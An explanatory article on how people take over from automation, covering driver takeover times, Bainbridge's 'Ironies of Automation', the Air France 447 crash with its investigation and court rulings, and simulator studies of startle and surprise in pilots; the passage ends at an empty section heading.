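# How long people need to take over from automation, and whether they can when it runs at machine speed

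## What a person has to do to take over from a machine

In research on automation, a takeover happens when a person resumes control of a task that a machine was performing. People need to take over when automation handles most of a job but not all of it, such as when an autopilot disconnects in mid-flight, a car reaches the end of the road it can handle, or a trading program starts placing orders that nobody intended. The people who study takeovers mostly work in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems perform together. Much of the early work dealt with aircraft and industrial plants, and studies of drivers have multiplied since about 2010. In all these settings, people can usually get their hands on the controls within seconds, but they take longer to understand what is going on, and sometimes they never do.

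### A driver, a phone and a closed lane

Suppose a driver is reading a message on her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway. The car has conditional automation, which means that it steers and brakes by itself on certain roads and the driver may do something else in the meantime. Roadworks have closed her lane further ahead, and the car's software cannot deal with roadworks, so a chime sounds and the seat vibrates. This is a takeover request, the signal an automated system gives when a person needs to resume control.

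The time budget is the time between the request to take over and the moment when it is too late to act. For a car, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, treats it as the time until the car, at its present speed, reaches the obstacle or whatever else the system cannot handle. If the automation fails without making a request, the time budget starts at the failure, and the person may not know that it has started.

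Takeover time runs from the request, or from the failure, to the person's first control input. According to Liang and colleagues, experimenters usually count an input when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10%. Their review treats this as the driver's first conscious input, but such a threshold doesn't seem to me to show that the input was conscious, because a driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees before understanding why the seat is shaking. Average takeover times in published experiments range from under one second to almost twenty.

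When the chime sounds, the driver lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose 1995 definition most of this literature uses, gave it three levels. The first is perceiving what matters, such as the cones ahead and the van in the mirror. A driver who has reached only this level does not yet know what to do. The second is understanding what these things mean, in this case that the lane ends and the van is gaining on her. The third is projecting what comes next. The van will be alongside in about four seconds, so she should either move over now or wait until it has passed.

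She is also out of the loop, the state of a person who has stopped following what the automation does and so lacks situation awareness. The "loop" probably comes from control engineering, where a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses again. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, a working group from universities, carmakers and public agencies, found that even its own members disagreed about what the loop was, and set about fixing the terms. A driver who controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop. A driver who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of it, and this holds even with both hands on the wheel. So a driver who has grabbed the wheel at the sound of the chime, and has not yet worked out why it sounded, is still out of the loop. (The group adds that these are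 degrees of engagement on a continuum, and that monitoring includes understanding how the situation will develop. Staring at the road does not qualify.)

Awareness recovery time is how long a person returning to a task needs to regain usable situation awareness, and it is usually longer than takeover time. Stabilisation time is how long after takeover the person needs to control the system as steadily as someone who had been in control throughout. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from a British driverless-car project, gives a stabilisation time of 35 to 40 seconds for steering at 70 mph, citing a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014), *Transition to manual*.

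### Whether there is enough time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), divides a takeover into perceiving the signal, processing the information, choosing a response, getting hands and feet back into position, and acting. It helps to divide the steps slightly differently and include the machine's response. The person has to notice that something has changed, look at the situation, understand it, decide what to do, act, and then wait for the action to take effect. The wait is a few seconds in a car but can be many minutes in a large industrial plant.

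Experimenters can observe and time several of these steps directly. Zhang and colleagues list the usual measures: when the driver's gaze first shifts, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver makes the first input. Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they have to infer it.

Startle and surprise can both slow a person who is taking over. Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, and it lasts until they find a new explanation. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that either can occur without the other. A loud noise can startle someone who was waiting for it, and a problem that develops slowly can surprise a pilot without startling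 them.

A takeover can succeed only if the stages fit into the time available:

time budget ≥ notice + look + understand + decide + act + take effect

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the takeover request comes 300 metres before a closed lane, so the time budget is 10 seconds. The driver avoids the closure by changing lanes at constant speed.

| Stage | Next lane empty (seconds) | Van in the next lane (seconds) |
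|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Look | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Understand | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Decide | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Act | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lane change takes effect | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 12.0 |

If the lane beside her is empty, she finishes the lane change with half a second to spare. If the van is there, she needs longer to judge the gap, starts steering after 8.5 seconds, and is less than halfway through the lane change when she reaches the cones. If the chime alarms her and she steers after 2 seconds without checking the mirror, her takeover time is short but she hits the van. The inequality covers only time, so a driver can always satisfy it by skipping the stage in which she would have worked out which way to steer.

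At 20 metres per second, the same 300 metres would give her 15 seconds, which is enough in both cases. This is one reason Liang and colleagues doubt that any fixed number of seconds will do.

Adding up the time for each stage gives only an approximate total. The true total is shorter when stages overlap, as when a driver moves their hands to the wheel while searching the road. It is longer when an action has an unexpected result, because the person must then look and understand again.

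Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into takeover time and a buffer, which has to cover everything after the driver's first input, including the manoeuvre and any corrections. They compared the budgets recommended in earlier studies with the takeover times in those studies, and found a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a mean buffer of 6.0 seconds. On these figures, the driver's first input comes less than a third of the way through the recommended budget.

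They also warn against designing for the average driver. Takeover times are right-skewed, so a fair number of people take much longer than the mean, and a time budget based on the mean is too short for them. A longer budget would help, but when a request comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Bainbridge's argument

So far this section has treated the person's abilities as fixed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself erodes those abilities, and so lengthens the time a person needs to take over. The five-page paper is mainly about process control, which means keeping temperatures, flows and pressures at the right levels in a chemical plant or power station, but it includes some examples from the flight deck. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that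 produces the direct opposite of what one would expect.

A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable may try to remove the operator from the plant, but the operator is still left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given them little thought. The two kinds of task left are monitoring the automation to check that it is working properly and, when it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

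Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant from one level of output to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators let it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has since only watched the automation may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people gain this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge also reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

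When an operator takes over, something has probably gone wrong, so the process is behaving oddly and needs unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither. A practised operator can make an adjustment and trust it, but one who is out of practice must wait to see what each adjustment does, and will find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Undoing those corrections adds work.

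Taking over from a machine requires understanding the situation as well as touching the controls. Bainbridge observes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This gave them predictions and half-made decisions about the plant, more than a list of readings. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation has no time to prepare this way, and can act quickly only on minimal information.

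Bainbridge thought that operators could not pay attention the whole time a machine was in control. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so part of the time budget is gone before anyone knows there is a problem. Where a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

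Bainbridge's account is an argument from process control, based on other people's studies, some observations from industry and a good deal of reasoning, with no experiment of her own. She gives no citation for the half hour in the control room, so it can't be treated as a measurement for cars or cockpits. Experiments from around the same time support one step in her argument. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. But some of the evidence Bainbridge cites points the other way. In one set of studies, manual control gave better results for a single simple task, but pilots in a complex cockpit simulator did better with the autopilot. In another, pilots facing an emergency in the aircraft reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was flying, presumably because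 it left them free to think.

The paper has nonetheless become one of the most cited in its field. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by late 2016. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, argues that accidents since 1983 have continued to illustrate her points. They probably have, but accidents can show only that the pattern occurs, not how often people take over without trouble, because uneventful takeovers are seldom reported.

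Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. This is an example of a safe stop, a state that a system reaches without human help. Where the process can be left alone for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For failures that are over within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

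The difficult cases lie in between, where a process cannot be stopped and somebody has to stabilise it. Her example is an aircraft in the air. She thought operators could sometimes gain time in such cases with responses practised so often on a simulator that they need little thought, provided the designers had understood every category of failure in advance.

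## Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected

Bainbridge's example of a process that nobody can stop was an aircraft in the air. On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. It hit the sea 263 seconds later with both engines running, and all 228 people on board died. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The BEA investigates accidents to prevent more of them and has no power to assign blame. The report's timeline comes from the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder, which a search team raised from a depth of 3,900 metres almost two years after the crash.

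### The timeline

The flight carried three pilots so that each could rest. The captain left the cockpit for his break at 2:02 UTC, eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, aged 32, was the pilot flying, who in cruise looks after the autopilot and takes over from it if necessary. The co-pilot in the left-hand seat, aged 37, was the pilot not flying, who monitors the flight and deals with failures. He had 4,479 hours on the aircraft type, compared with his colleague's 807.

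The crew were crossing the belt of storm clouds near the equator. The turbulence was light. The pilot flying had said several times that he would like to climb out of the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to climb as far as he wanted.

The A330 calculates its airspeed using three pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes faster than their heaters could clear them. The calculated speeds dropped and no longer matched, and at 2 h 10 min 05 the autopilot disconnected. Such blockages usually last a minute or two.

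| Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying says "I have the controls". |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds for less than a second, and again at 8 seconds. |
| 11 | The pilot not flying says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 | The left display shows a valid speed again after 29 seconds of wrong readings. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots. |
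| 45 | The pilot not flying starts calling the captain. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying sets full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| About 60 | The three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots. The aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet and begins to fall. |
| 92 | The pilot not flying says "controls to the left" and takes over. The pilot flying takes the controls back almost at once, without a word. |
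| 97 | The captain comes back into the cockpit. |
| 100 | The stall warning stops after 54 seconds. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 117 | The pilot flying says "I have no more displays". |
| About 132 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| About 222 | Both co-pilots move their controls at the same time. The pilot flying says "go ahead you have the controls". |
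| 252 | The ground proximity warning sounds. |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The pilot flying took over quickly, announcing it within about a second of the disconnection. He first moved his sidestick, the small lever Airbus pilots steer with, about two seconds after the disconnection. By then a gust had rolled the aircraft 8 degrees to the right. He reacted slightly faster than the average driver in Liang and colleagues' review.

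The pilot flying made inputs that were far too large. He moved the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings and also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The pilot not flying was reading out fault messages and noticed the climb only after some 20 seconds. He told his colleague several times to descend, and the pilot flying lowered the nose to a little above 6 degrees by second 44. The pilot not flying probably thought the correction was under way, and he went back to looking for the fault. The continuous stall warning began at second 46.

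### Why the aircraft stalled and the warning fell silent

A wing's lift depends on the speed of the air and on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Increasing this angle increases lift, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift drops and drag grows. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack. At cruising altitude, an A330 at 80% of the speed of sound flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle at which its stall warning sounds. The climb used up this margin because the aircraft lost speed as it gained height, and a slower wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight.

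The A330's displays show pilots the pitch, which is the angle between the nose and the horizon, but not the angle of attack. In the last recorded second, the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forward, with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon and its engines at high power. Someone looking only at pitch and thrust would have expected a climb.

The A330's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called the control law. Under normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall, so a pilot cannot stall the aircraft by pulling back the stick. On flight 447, the computers rejected all three airspeeds and switched to alternate law, which has a stall warning but no such limit. Sideways stick movements now acted directly on the surfaces that roll the aircraft, while fore-and-aft movements worked much as before.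 The pilot flying therefore had to handle the two axes differently, at a height where he had no practice in flying by hand.

The stall warning is a synthetic voice that repeats "stall", followed by a cricket sound. Wrong speed data silenced it twice. The warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). With all three probes iced, the computers used a Mach number that was far too low, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. As a result, the early warning stopped after a fraction of a second when it should have lasted several seconds.

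The stall warning stopped at second 100 for a different reason. The software treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly and bad readings could cause a false warning. By then the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, and air was entering the speed probes at such a slant that the measured speeds fell below that threshold. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its deepest. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning came back.

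A pilot who went by the sound would therefore have concluded that lowering the nose brings on a stall. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the pattern was inconsistent. The warning came back ten times after second 100, and the BEA ties two of these to inputs that raised the nose. The BEA says only that the repeated starting and stopping made it harder for the captain to work out what was happening.

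### What the pilots understood

In Endsley's terms, both co-pilots reached the first level of situation awareness. They saw that the speeds were wrong and said so within about 11 seconds. The pilot not flying also saw that the aircraft was climbing. Neither mentioned the continuous stall warning or the buffet, the heavy shaking that accompanies a stall, which probably reached the cockpit two seconds after the warning began.

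The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. At second 97 he said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the thrust back to idle, and shortly afterwards he tried to extend the speedbrakes. The BEA lists possible reasons for this belief: the noise of the air, the shaking, an arrow on his speed display that indicated acceleration around the time the warning began, and a fault message that gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Pilots also learn in their theory courses to fear excessive speed as much as a stall, although modern wings have made excessive speed much less dangerous. Earlier, however, he had set full thrust, which makes sense in a stall but not when the aircraft is going too fast. He doesn't seem to have settled on either diagnosis.

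The captain's case is more telling because he had not been startled at the controls and had more flying hours than either co-pilot. After just under ten minutes away, he returned to an aircraft still near its cruising altitude, with its nose up and its engines near full power, and two colleagues who told him that they had lost control and tried everything. Three seconds later the stall warning stopped. To diagnose the problem, he would have had to ask what had happened and in what order, but he had only 166 seconds, too little time for that, and he never identified the stall. Unlike Bainbridge's operators before a shift, he had no chance to get a feel for the situation first.

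The crew's time budget was less than two minutes, not the full 263 seconds. By about second 115 the angle of attack had settled at around 40 degrees, and the BEA thinks that only an exceptionally determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered from there. The crew's own actions largely created this deadline. When the investigators simulated the first 49 seconds without any inputs from the pilot flying, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. Somebody would have had to level the wings at some point, but otherwise the safest course in the first half minute was to do very little.

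### The procedure nobody called for

Airbus had a procedure for this failure. The crew sets a known pitch and thrust from memory, which keeps the aircraft safe whatever the speed displays show, then switches off the remaining automatic aids and looks up more exact values in a table. Bainbridge recommended this kind of rehearsed response. All three pilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator in the 2008–2009 training season, and the pilot flying had done so as recently as February 2009, but none of them called for the procedure.

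The BEA set up a group of pilots, a cognitive scientist and a doctor to find out why the crew acted as they did. For each action, the group asked whether another crew would have done the same. It treated the accident partly as a test of designers' and regulators' assumptions about pilots. The group argued that a rehearsed response works only if the crew notice the signs of the problem, believe them and link them to the right procedure without first having to work out the whole situation. On Flight 447, each of these conditions failed to some degree.

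The crew noticed the disconnection because it came with a loud alarm, while the falling speed was only a changing number on a display. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the ECAM, the screen that lists faults, showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control and the switch to alternate law, and no message mentioned the airspeed. Messages replaced one another quickly as their priorities changed, and the pilot not flying read them out in no particular order.

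The simulator exercise produced inconsistent speeds but, unlike the accident, no fault messages, so the pilots had not learned to connect a screen full of messages with the procedure. Crews had also practised the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude. Air France's manual called for it when the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, which pilots tended to take to mean a risk of hitting the ground. At 35,000 feet, the condition may not have seemed to apply.

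The two co-pilots divided the work correctly at the start, with one flying and the other looking into the failure. But the pilot flying never said what path he was aiming for, and the pilot not flying told him to descend without giving him a pitch or an altitude. Neither could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick, especially at night and in cloud. At some point before second 45, the pilot not flying switched the source of the data on his colleague's display, apparently to give him a correct speed reading. The original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the wrong reading.

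The co-pilots' relative seniority made this worse. The captain had implicitly made the pilot flying his deputy, although he was the less experienced co-pilot, and had not said so in front of both men. After the disconnection the pilot not flying took the lead in practice, but neither man said that their roles had changed. Air France gave co-pilots no specific training in standing in for a captain.

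### Crews who lost their speeds and kept control

The BEA also examined 13 other flights on which an A330 or its sister aircraft, the A340, lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Five airlines operated these flights, four of which were Air France's. Conditions were similar, with high altitude, unstable air, cloud and some turbulence. The autopilot disconnected on every flight, and on 12 the control law changed to alternate for the rest of the flight. The longest period of continuously invalid speed was 3 minutes 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on the left display of flight 447. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of speed and altitude.

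These crews managed this without following the procedure. The recordings and the crews' accounts show no sign that any of them applied even the part that pilots are supposed to know by heart. Four crews did not recognise the failure as unreliable airspeed, and two of those thought that the angle-of-attack readings disagreed. The stall warning sounded on nine flights. In another set of 17 similar events, which overlaps slightly with the 13, many crews said that the warning surprised them and that they tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation.

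The crew of flight 447 was not unusual in missing the procedure and ignoring the warning. The other crews, however, held the cruise attitude or descended. Apart from five deliberate descents, the largest of 3,500 feet, they kept their altitude within about a thousand feet. They knew where the nose was pointing and kept it there, which was enough because the probes thawed. A pilot can survive this failure without knowing its cause, provided he knows what the aircraft is doing. On flight 447, the search for the cause took attention away from monitoring the flight path.

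In November 2003, an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM lost at least two probes to ice at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the pilots pushed the nose down hard. After four violent minutes they had deviated by less than 600 feet from their altitude. The angle of attack reached 10 degrees, the point at which test pilots later judged the shaking on an A330 severe enough to deter anyone from going further. The TAM pilots made much the same initial mistake as the crew of flight 447 but responded differently to the stall warning.

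These 13 flights have weaknesses as a control group. The sample is small, and the investigators chose only flights for which they had crew reports and recordings, which excluded several known events. The TAM flight was left out because its crew filed no report, which suggests that the selection may have favoured calmer flights. The circumstances also varied in ways that nobody controlled, so comparing these flights with flight 447 can't show which differences mattered.

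### Startle, training, design or dependence on automation

The BEA explains the first few seconds by a "startle effect", a term that covers both startle and surprise as the previous section defined them. An alarm went off in a quiet cockpit at night, and the pilot flying had been worrying about the weather for some time. The TAM flight shows that another crew could react in the same way. But startle is brief, and the nose-up inputs continued. The investigators find the initial reaction fairly easy to understand, but not its persistence. They offer several possible reasons for it, such as attention fixed on the rolling movement or a half-conscious return to the plan of climbing out of the cloud. Surprise can last longer than startle, and this crew never found the explanation that would have ended it. Simulator experiments can test how much either one degrades a pilot's flying.

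The evidence that training mattered is stronger for what happened after the first seconds. Both co-pilots had practised approaching a stall only in their basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for the A320, a smaller Airbus. They practised at about 10,000 feet, where the margin is wider, and knew that the warning was coming. Neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and crews got no practice at it on ordinary flights because the autopilot was flying. When the warning sounded, the pilot flying applied full thrust and pitched the nose up about 12 degrees. This resembles the response for a stall warning just after take-off, which prescribes 12.5 degrees. The BEA thinks he may have remembered this number and kept to it without recalling that it was for another phase of flight. At 38,000 feet the engines lacked the reserve of power they have just after take-off. Air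 France's manuals did explain the physics of high-altitude flight, in 38 pages.

The design of the cockpit gave him some reasons to pull back on the stick. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display, shows a pilot which way to steer. Under the procedure, the crew should have switched it off. As the speed data came and went, the crossbars automatically disappeared and reappeared, and their target changed from holding the cruise altitude to holding a rate of climb. From second 42 to second 95, while the stall warning was sounding, they showed a climb of 1,400 feet a minute as the target. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and may have made the pilots less receptive to other sounds. Research on pilots and other operators suggests that under heavy workload people favour what they see over what they hear. He also couldn't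 rely on the feel of the stick to recognise the stall. On a conventional aircraft a pilot has to pull harder as the aircraft slows towards a stall, but under alternate law an A330 can slow down and stall with the stick in its neutral position.

All this makes the crew's errors more understandable, but the other A330 crews had the same displays, including flight directors that disappeared and came back, and they held their aircraft steady.

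Dependence on automation is the explanation closest to Bainbridge's argument, and the BEA touches on it only indirectly. It notes that crews in cruise trust the autopilot because it is so reliable, and that training did not make up for how little they flew by hand. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Since pilots of such aircraft do most of their hand-flying around take-off and landing, he can't have had much practice. This fits his clumsy first inputs well, but it doesn't explain why he misread the situation, because pilots made the same mistake long before aircraft like the A330 existed. In December 1974, the pitot probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 iced up after the crew had not switched on their heating, and the displays showed speeds that were much too high. When the stall warning shook the control columns,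 the pilots took it for the buffeting of an aircraft flying too fast, tried to slow down, and stalled. The 727 had no computers that could have prevented a stall, so its crew had not learned to rely on any.

None of the four explanations alone separates flight 447 from the flights that landed, because those crews flew the same kind of aircraft, probably with similar habits and training. More plausibly, the causes acted in sequence. Startle and lack of practice would account for the first pull on the stick, and the messages, the crossbars and the overload of sounds would then have kept the two pilots from noticing its effect in time. The captain's absence for rest and the less experienced pilot being in charge may have made the difference, but one accident isn't enough to establish that.

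### Recommendations and the criminal case

The BEA addressed 41 recommendations to the French, European, American, Brazilian and Senegalese authorities and to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. They cover pilot training, simulators, cockpit design, the relief of captains, aircraft certification, how airlines report and share incidents, flight recorders, and search and rescue. The report also describes the work of an international committee of manufacturers, airlines, regulators and researchers on loss of control. The committee wanted pilots to practise recognising and escaping such situations throughout their careers, with exercises that really surprise them. Surprise is hard to arrange because trainees know that something will go wrong in a simulator session and often know what. The investigators also thought that a simulator could not reproduce all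 the ways an aircraft can lose its airspeed, and the committee warned that a simulator that behaves unrealistically near a stall could teach pilots the wrong thing.

French courts had to decide whether anyone besides the pilots was to blame. Air France and Airbus denied criminal liability and pointed to pilot error. In April 2023 a Paris criminal court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. 24.hu's *Ítéletet hoztak a 228 ember, köztük 5 magyar halálával járó Air France-katasztrófa* (2026) summarises the judgment as finding that people had made errors, but that no certain causal link connected these to the crash. The prosecutors, who had asked the court to drop the charges, then appealed. Under French law this meant a full new trial, which ran for eight weeks in the autumn of 2025.

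On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said the companies could have avoided it if they had grasped how serious the failure was.

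Prosecutors alleged poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Republic World's *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter*, and lawyers for the families argued that the pilots had no training for this kind of high-altitude emergency. The judgment runs to more than 400 pages. The judge's remarks reported by The Standard concern how well the companies understood the failure and do not mention training, so the conviction should not be treated as a ruling on how well Air France trained its pilots.

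The court's view of causation is also compatible with the flights that landed safely. A defendant could cite those flights as evidence that iced probes and confusing displays did not by themselves bring an aircraft down, but they also show that other crews were misreading the same failure and ignoring the warning. Some of these incidents happened before June 2009. Airlines had told pilots about them, but the BEA judged that the information was not enough to make crews treat blocked probes as a risk in cruise. Airbus said after the verdict that it would appeal. A further appeal would deal with points of law and would not re-examine what happened in the cockpit.

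## What startle and surprise do to pilots in simulators

Investigators can't tell from an accident such as the crash of flight 447 how much of a pilot's trouble came from startle and how much from surprise. Experimenters can get a better estimate by comparing how people perform after a loud noise that means nothing and after a quiet fault that makes no sense.

### How long a startle lasts

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, hunch their shoulders and bend their elbows, usually within a tenth of a second. The whole reflex lasts between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds. If the threat persists, a slower stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and quicker breathing.

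Some of the oldest measurements of how startle affects performance come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was interested in the effects of sonic booms. *Recovery of Motor Performance Following Startle* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1969) tested 30 male students, none of them pilots, who used a small control stick to keep a wandering spot of light at the centre of a screen. Two minutes into a half-hour session, they heard an unexpected 115-decibel burst of noise through their headphones. Their tracking error rose by 65% in the next five seconds, with more than half of the error in that period coming in the first two seconds. In the following five seconds, it was still 16% above its level before the noise. After ten seconds, the students did no worse than before the noise, and often slightly better.

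A second burst 15 minutes later raised the error by only 29%, but the students' tracking was already less accurate by then, and their error after the second burst was about as large as after the first. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that they had got used to the noise.

Thinking seems to take longer to recover than hand movements. Thackray and Touchstone reviewed an experiment in which a klaxon disrupted line tracing for one or two seconds but mental subtraction for 15. In another, sudden noise impaired people's decisions about matching symbols for 17 to 31 seconds. Thackray and Touchstone called the difference between motor and mental tasks tentative. In *Rate of initial recovery and subsequent radar monitoring performance*, Thackray and Touchstone (1983) used a simulated air traffic control display to compare how people recovered from a radar failure with and without a startling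 sound. Across the laboratory studies, information processing was impaired for somewhere between 17 and 60 seconds.

Martin and colleagues (2016) found that pilots in flight simulators also took longer to respond to an event when a startling stimulus came with it. The pilots did not have to react to anything surprising, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of surprise.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure startle and surprise in the same flights. They had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Six scenarios contained an event, such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a display that went black, and two were ordinary flights. Around the time of each event, the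 pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Slower clicking indicated less spare attention. After each scenario, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been, each from 1 to 5.

Each additional point on the startle scale was associated with a 49-millisecond delay on the number task. The effect was statistically reliable but small, about a fifth of a second between the bottom of the scale and the top. Ratings of surprise had no significant effect.

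The differences between scenarios were much larger. The lightning strike had the highest average startle rating (3.28), but pilots were no slower on the number task after it than during an ordinary take-off. The engine failure startled them less (2.76), but compared with their performance on the runway, it slowed their responses by almost half a second and reduced their accuracy by 30 percentage points. In that scenario, and in two others where pilots had to correct a roll or pitch, the slowing lasted throughout the 28 seconds that the researchers measured. Most of the load therefore seems to have come from the extra work of controlling the aircraft rather than from the startle.

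Other recent results are mixed too. Schwartz and colleagues (2025) found no impairment after startle on a laboratory task, and a slight improvement when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory can quickly make up for a startle because nothing threatens them.

Experience seems to help. Pilots with more flight hours slowed down less in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but they were also older, and the study can't separate the effects of age and experience. Thackray and Touchstone had found something similar among their students. The eight who tracked worst after both noises almost doubled their error after the first one, while the six who tracked best hardly changed. This difference is partly due to the researchers choosing the groups by their error after the noise, but the worse group had also been less accurate beforehand.

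### Why surprise can last longer

Landman, Groen and colleagues proposed a model that connects startle and surprise in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (2017). Annemarie Landman, a human factors researcher at Delft University of Technology, included a slightly simplified version in her doctoral thesis, *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (2019).

The model starts from an ordinary cycle in which a person perceives something, judges what it means, chooses an action, carries it out and perceives the result. A frame, which is knowledge in long-term memory about how a kind of situation works, what usually happens next and what to do about it, guides the whole cycle. It directs attention to what normally matters and lets the person act without much thought.

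Suppose a pilot in cruise hears a bang. She may judge it a threat almost at once, which sets off the startle response, raises her stress and draws her attention to the source of the noise. If a flask has fallen off a shelf, that fits her frame easily, so her surprise ends immediately and the cycle resumes. If she finds instead that the aircraft is turning with the controls centred, that doesn't fit her frame for a normal cruise. When the mismatch is large enough, she is surprised, and a slower, more deliberate judgement takes over. She must adapt her frame or replace it with another from memory, which Landman calls reframing. Once the new frame fits, she knows again where to look and what to do.

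Reframing can fail in several ways. The pilot may lack the experience that would have given her a suitable frame. Her old frame filters what she notices until she gives it up, so she may miss the evidence that would correct it. Stress draws her attention to whatever is loud or bright and takes up the working memory she needs to compare explanations, and it continues if the threat does. She may also settle on a new frame that is wrong. Startle and surprise are therefore more dangerous together than their separate effects would suggest, because startle fades within a minute but can disrupt the start of her search for an explanation, which can go on indefinitely.

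Landman ran two experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, to test the idea that frames affect what people see. She led volunteers who were not pilots to believe that the aircraft was banking in a certain way, then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows how far an aircraft is tilted. When the instrument contradicted their expectation, some misread it and rolled the wrong way. They did so too quickly for her to attribute the errors to being overwhelmed by startle. Some took a considerable time to correct their errors, although the information they needed was in front of them throughout.

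### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

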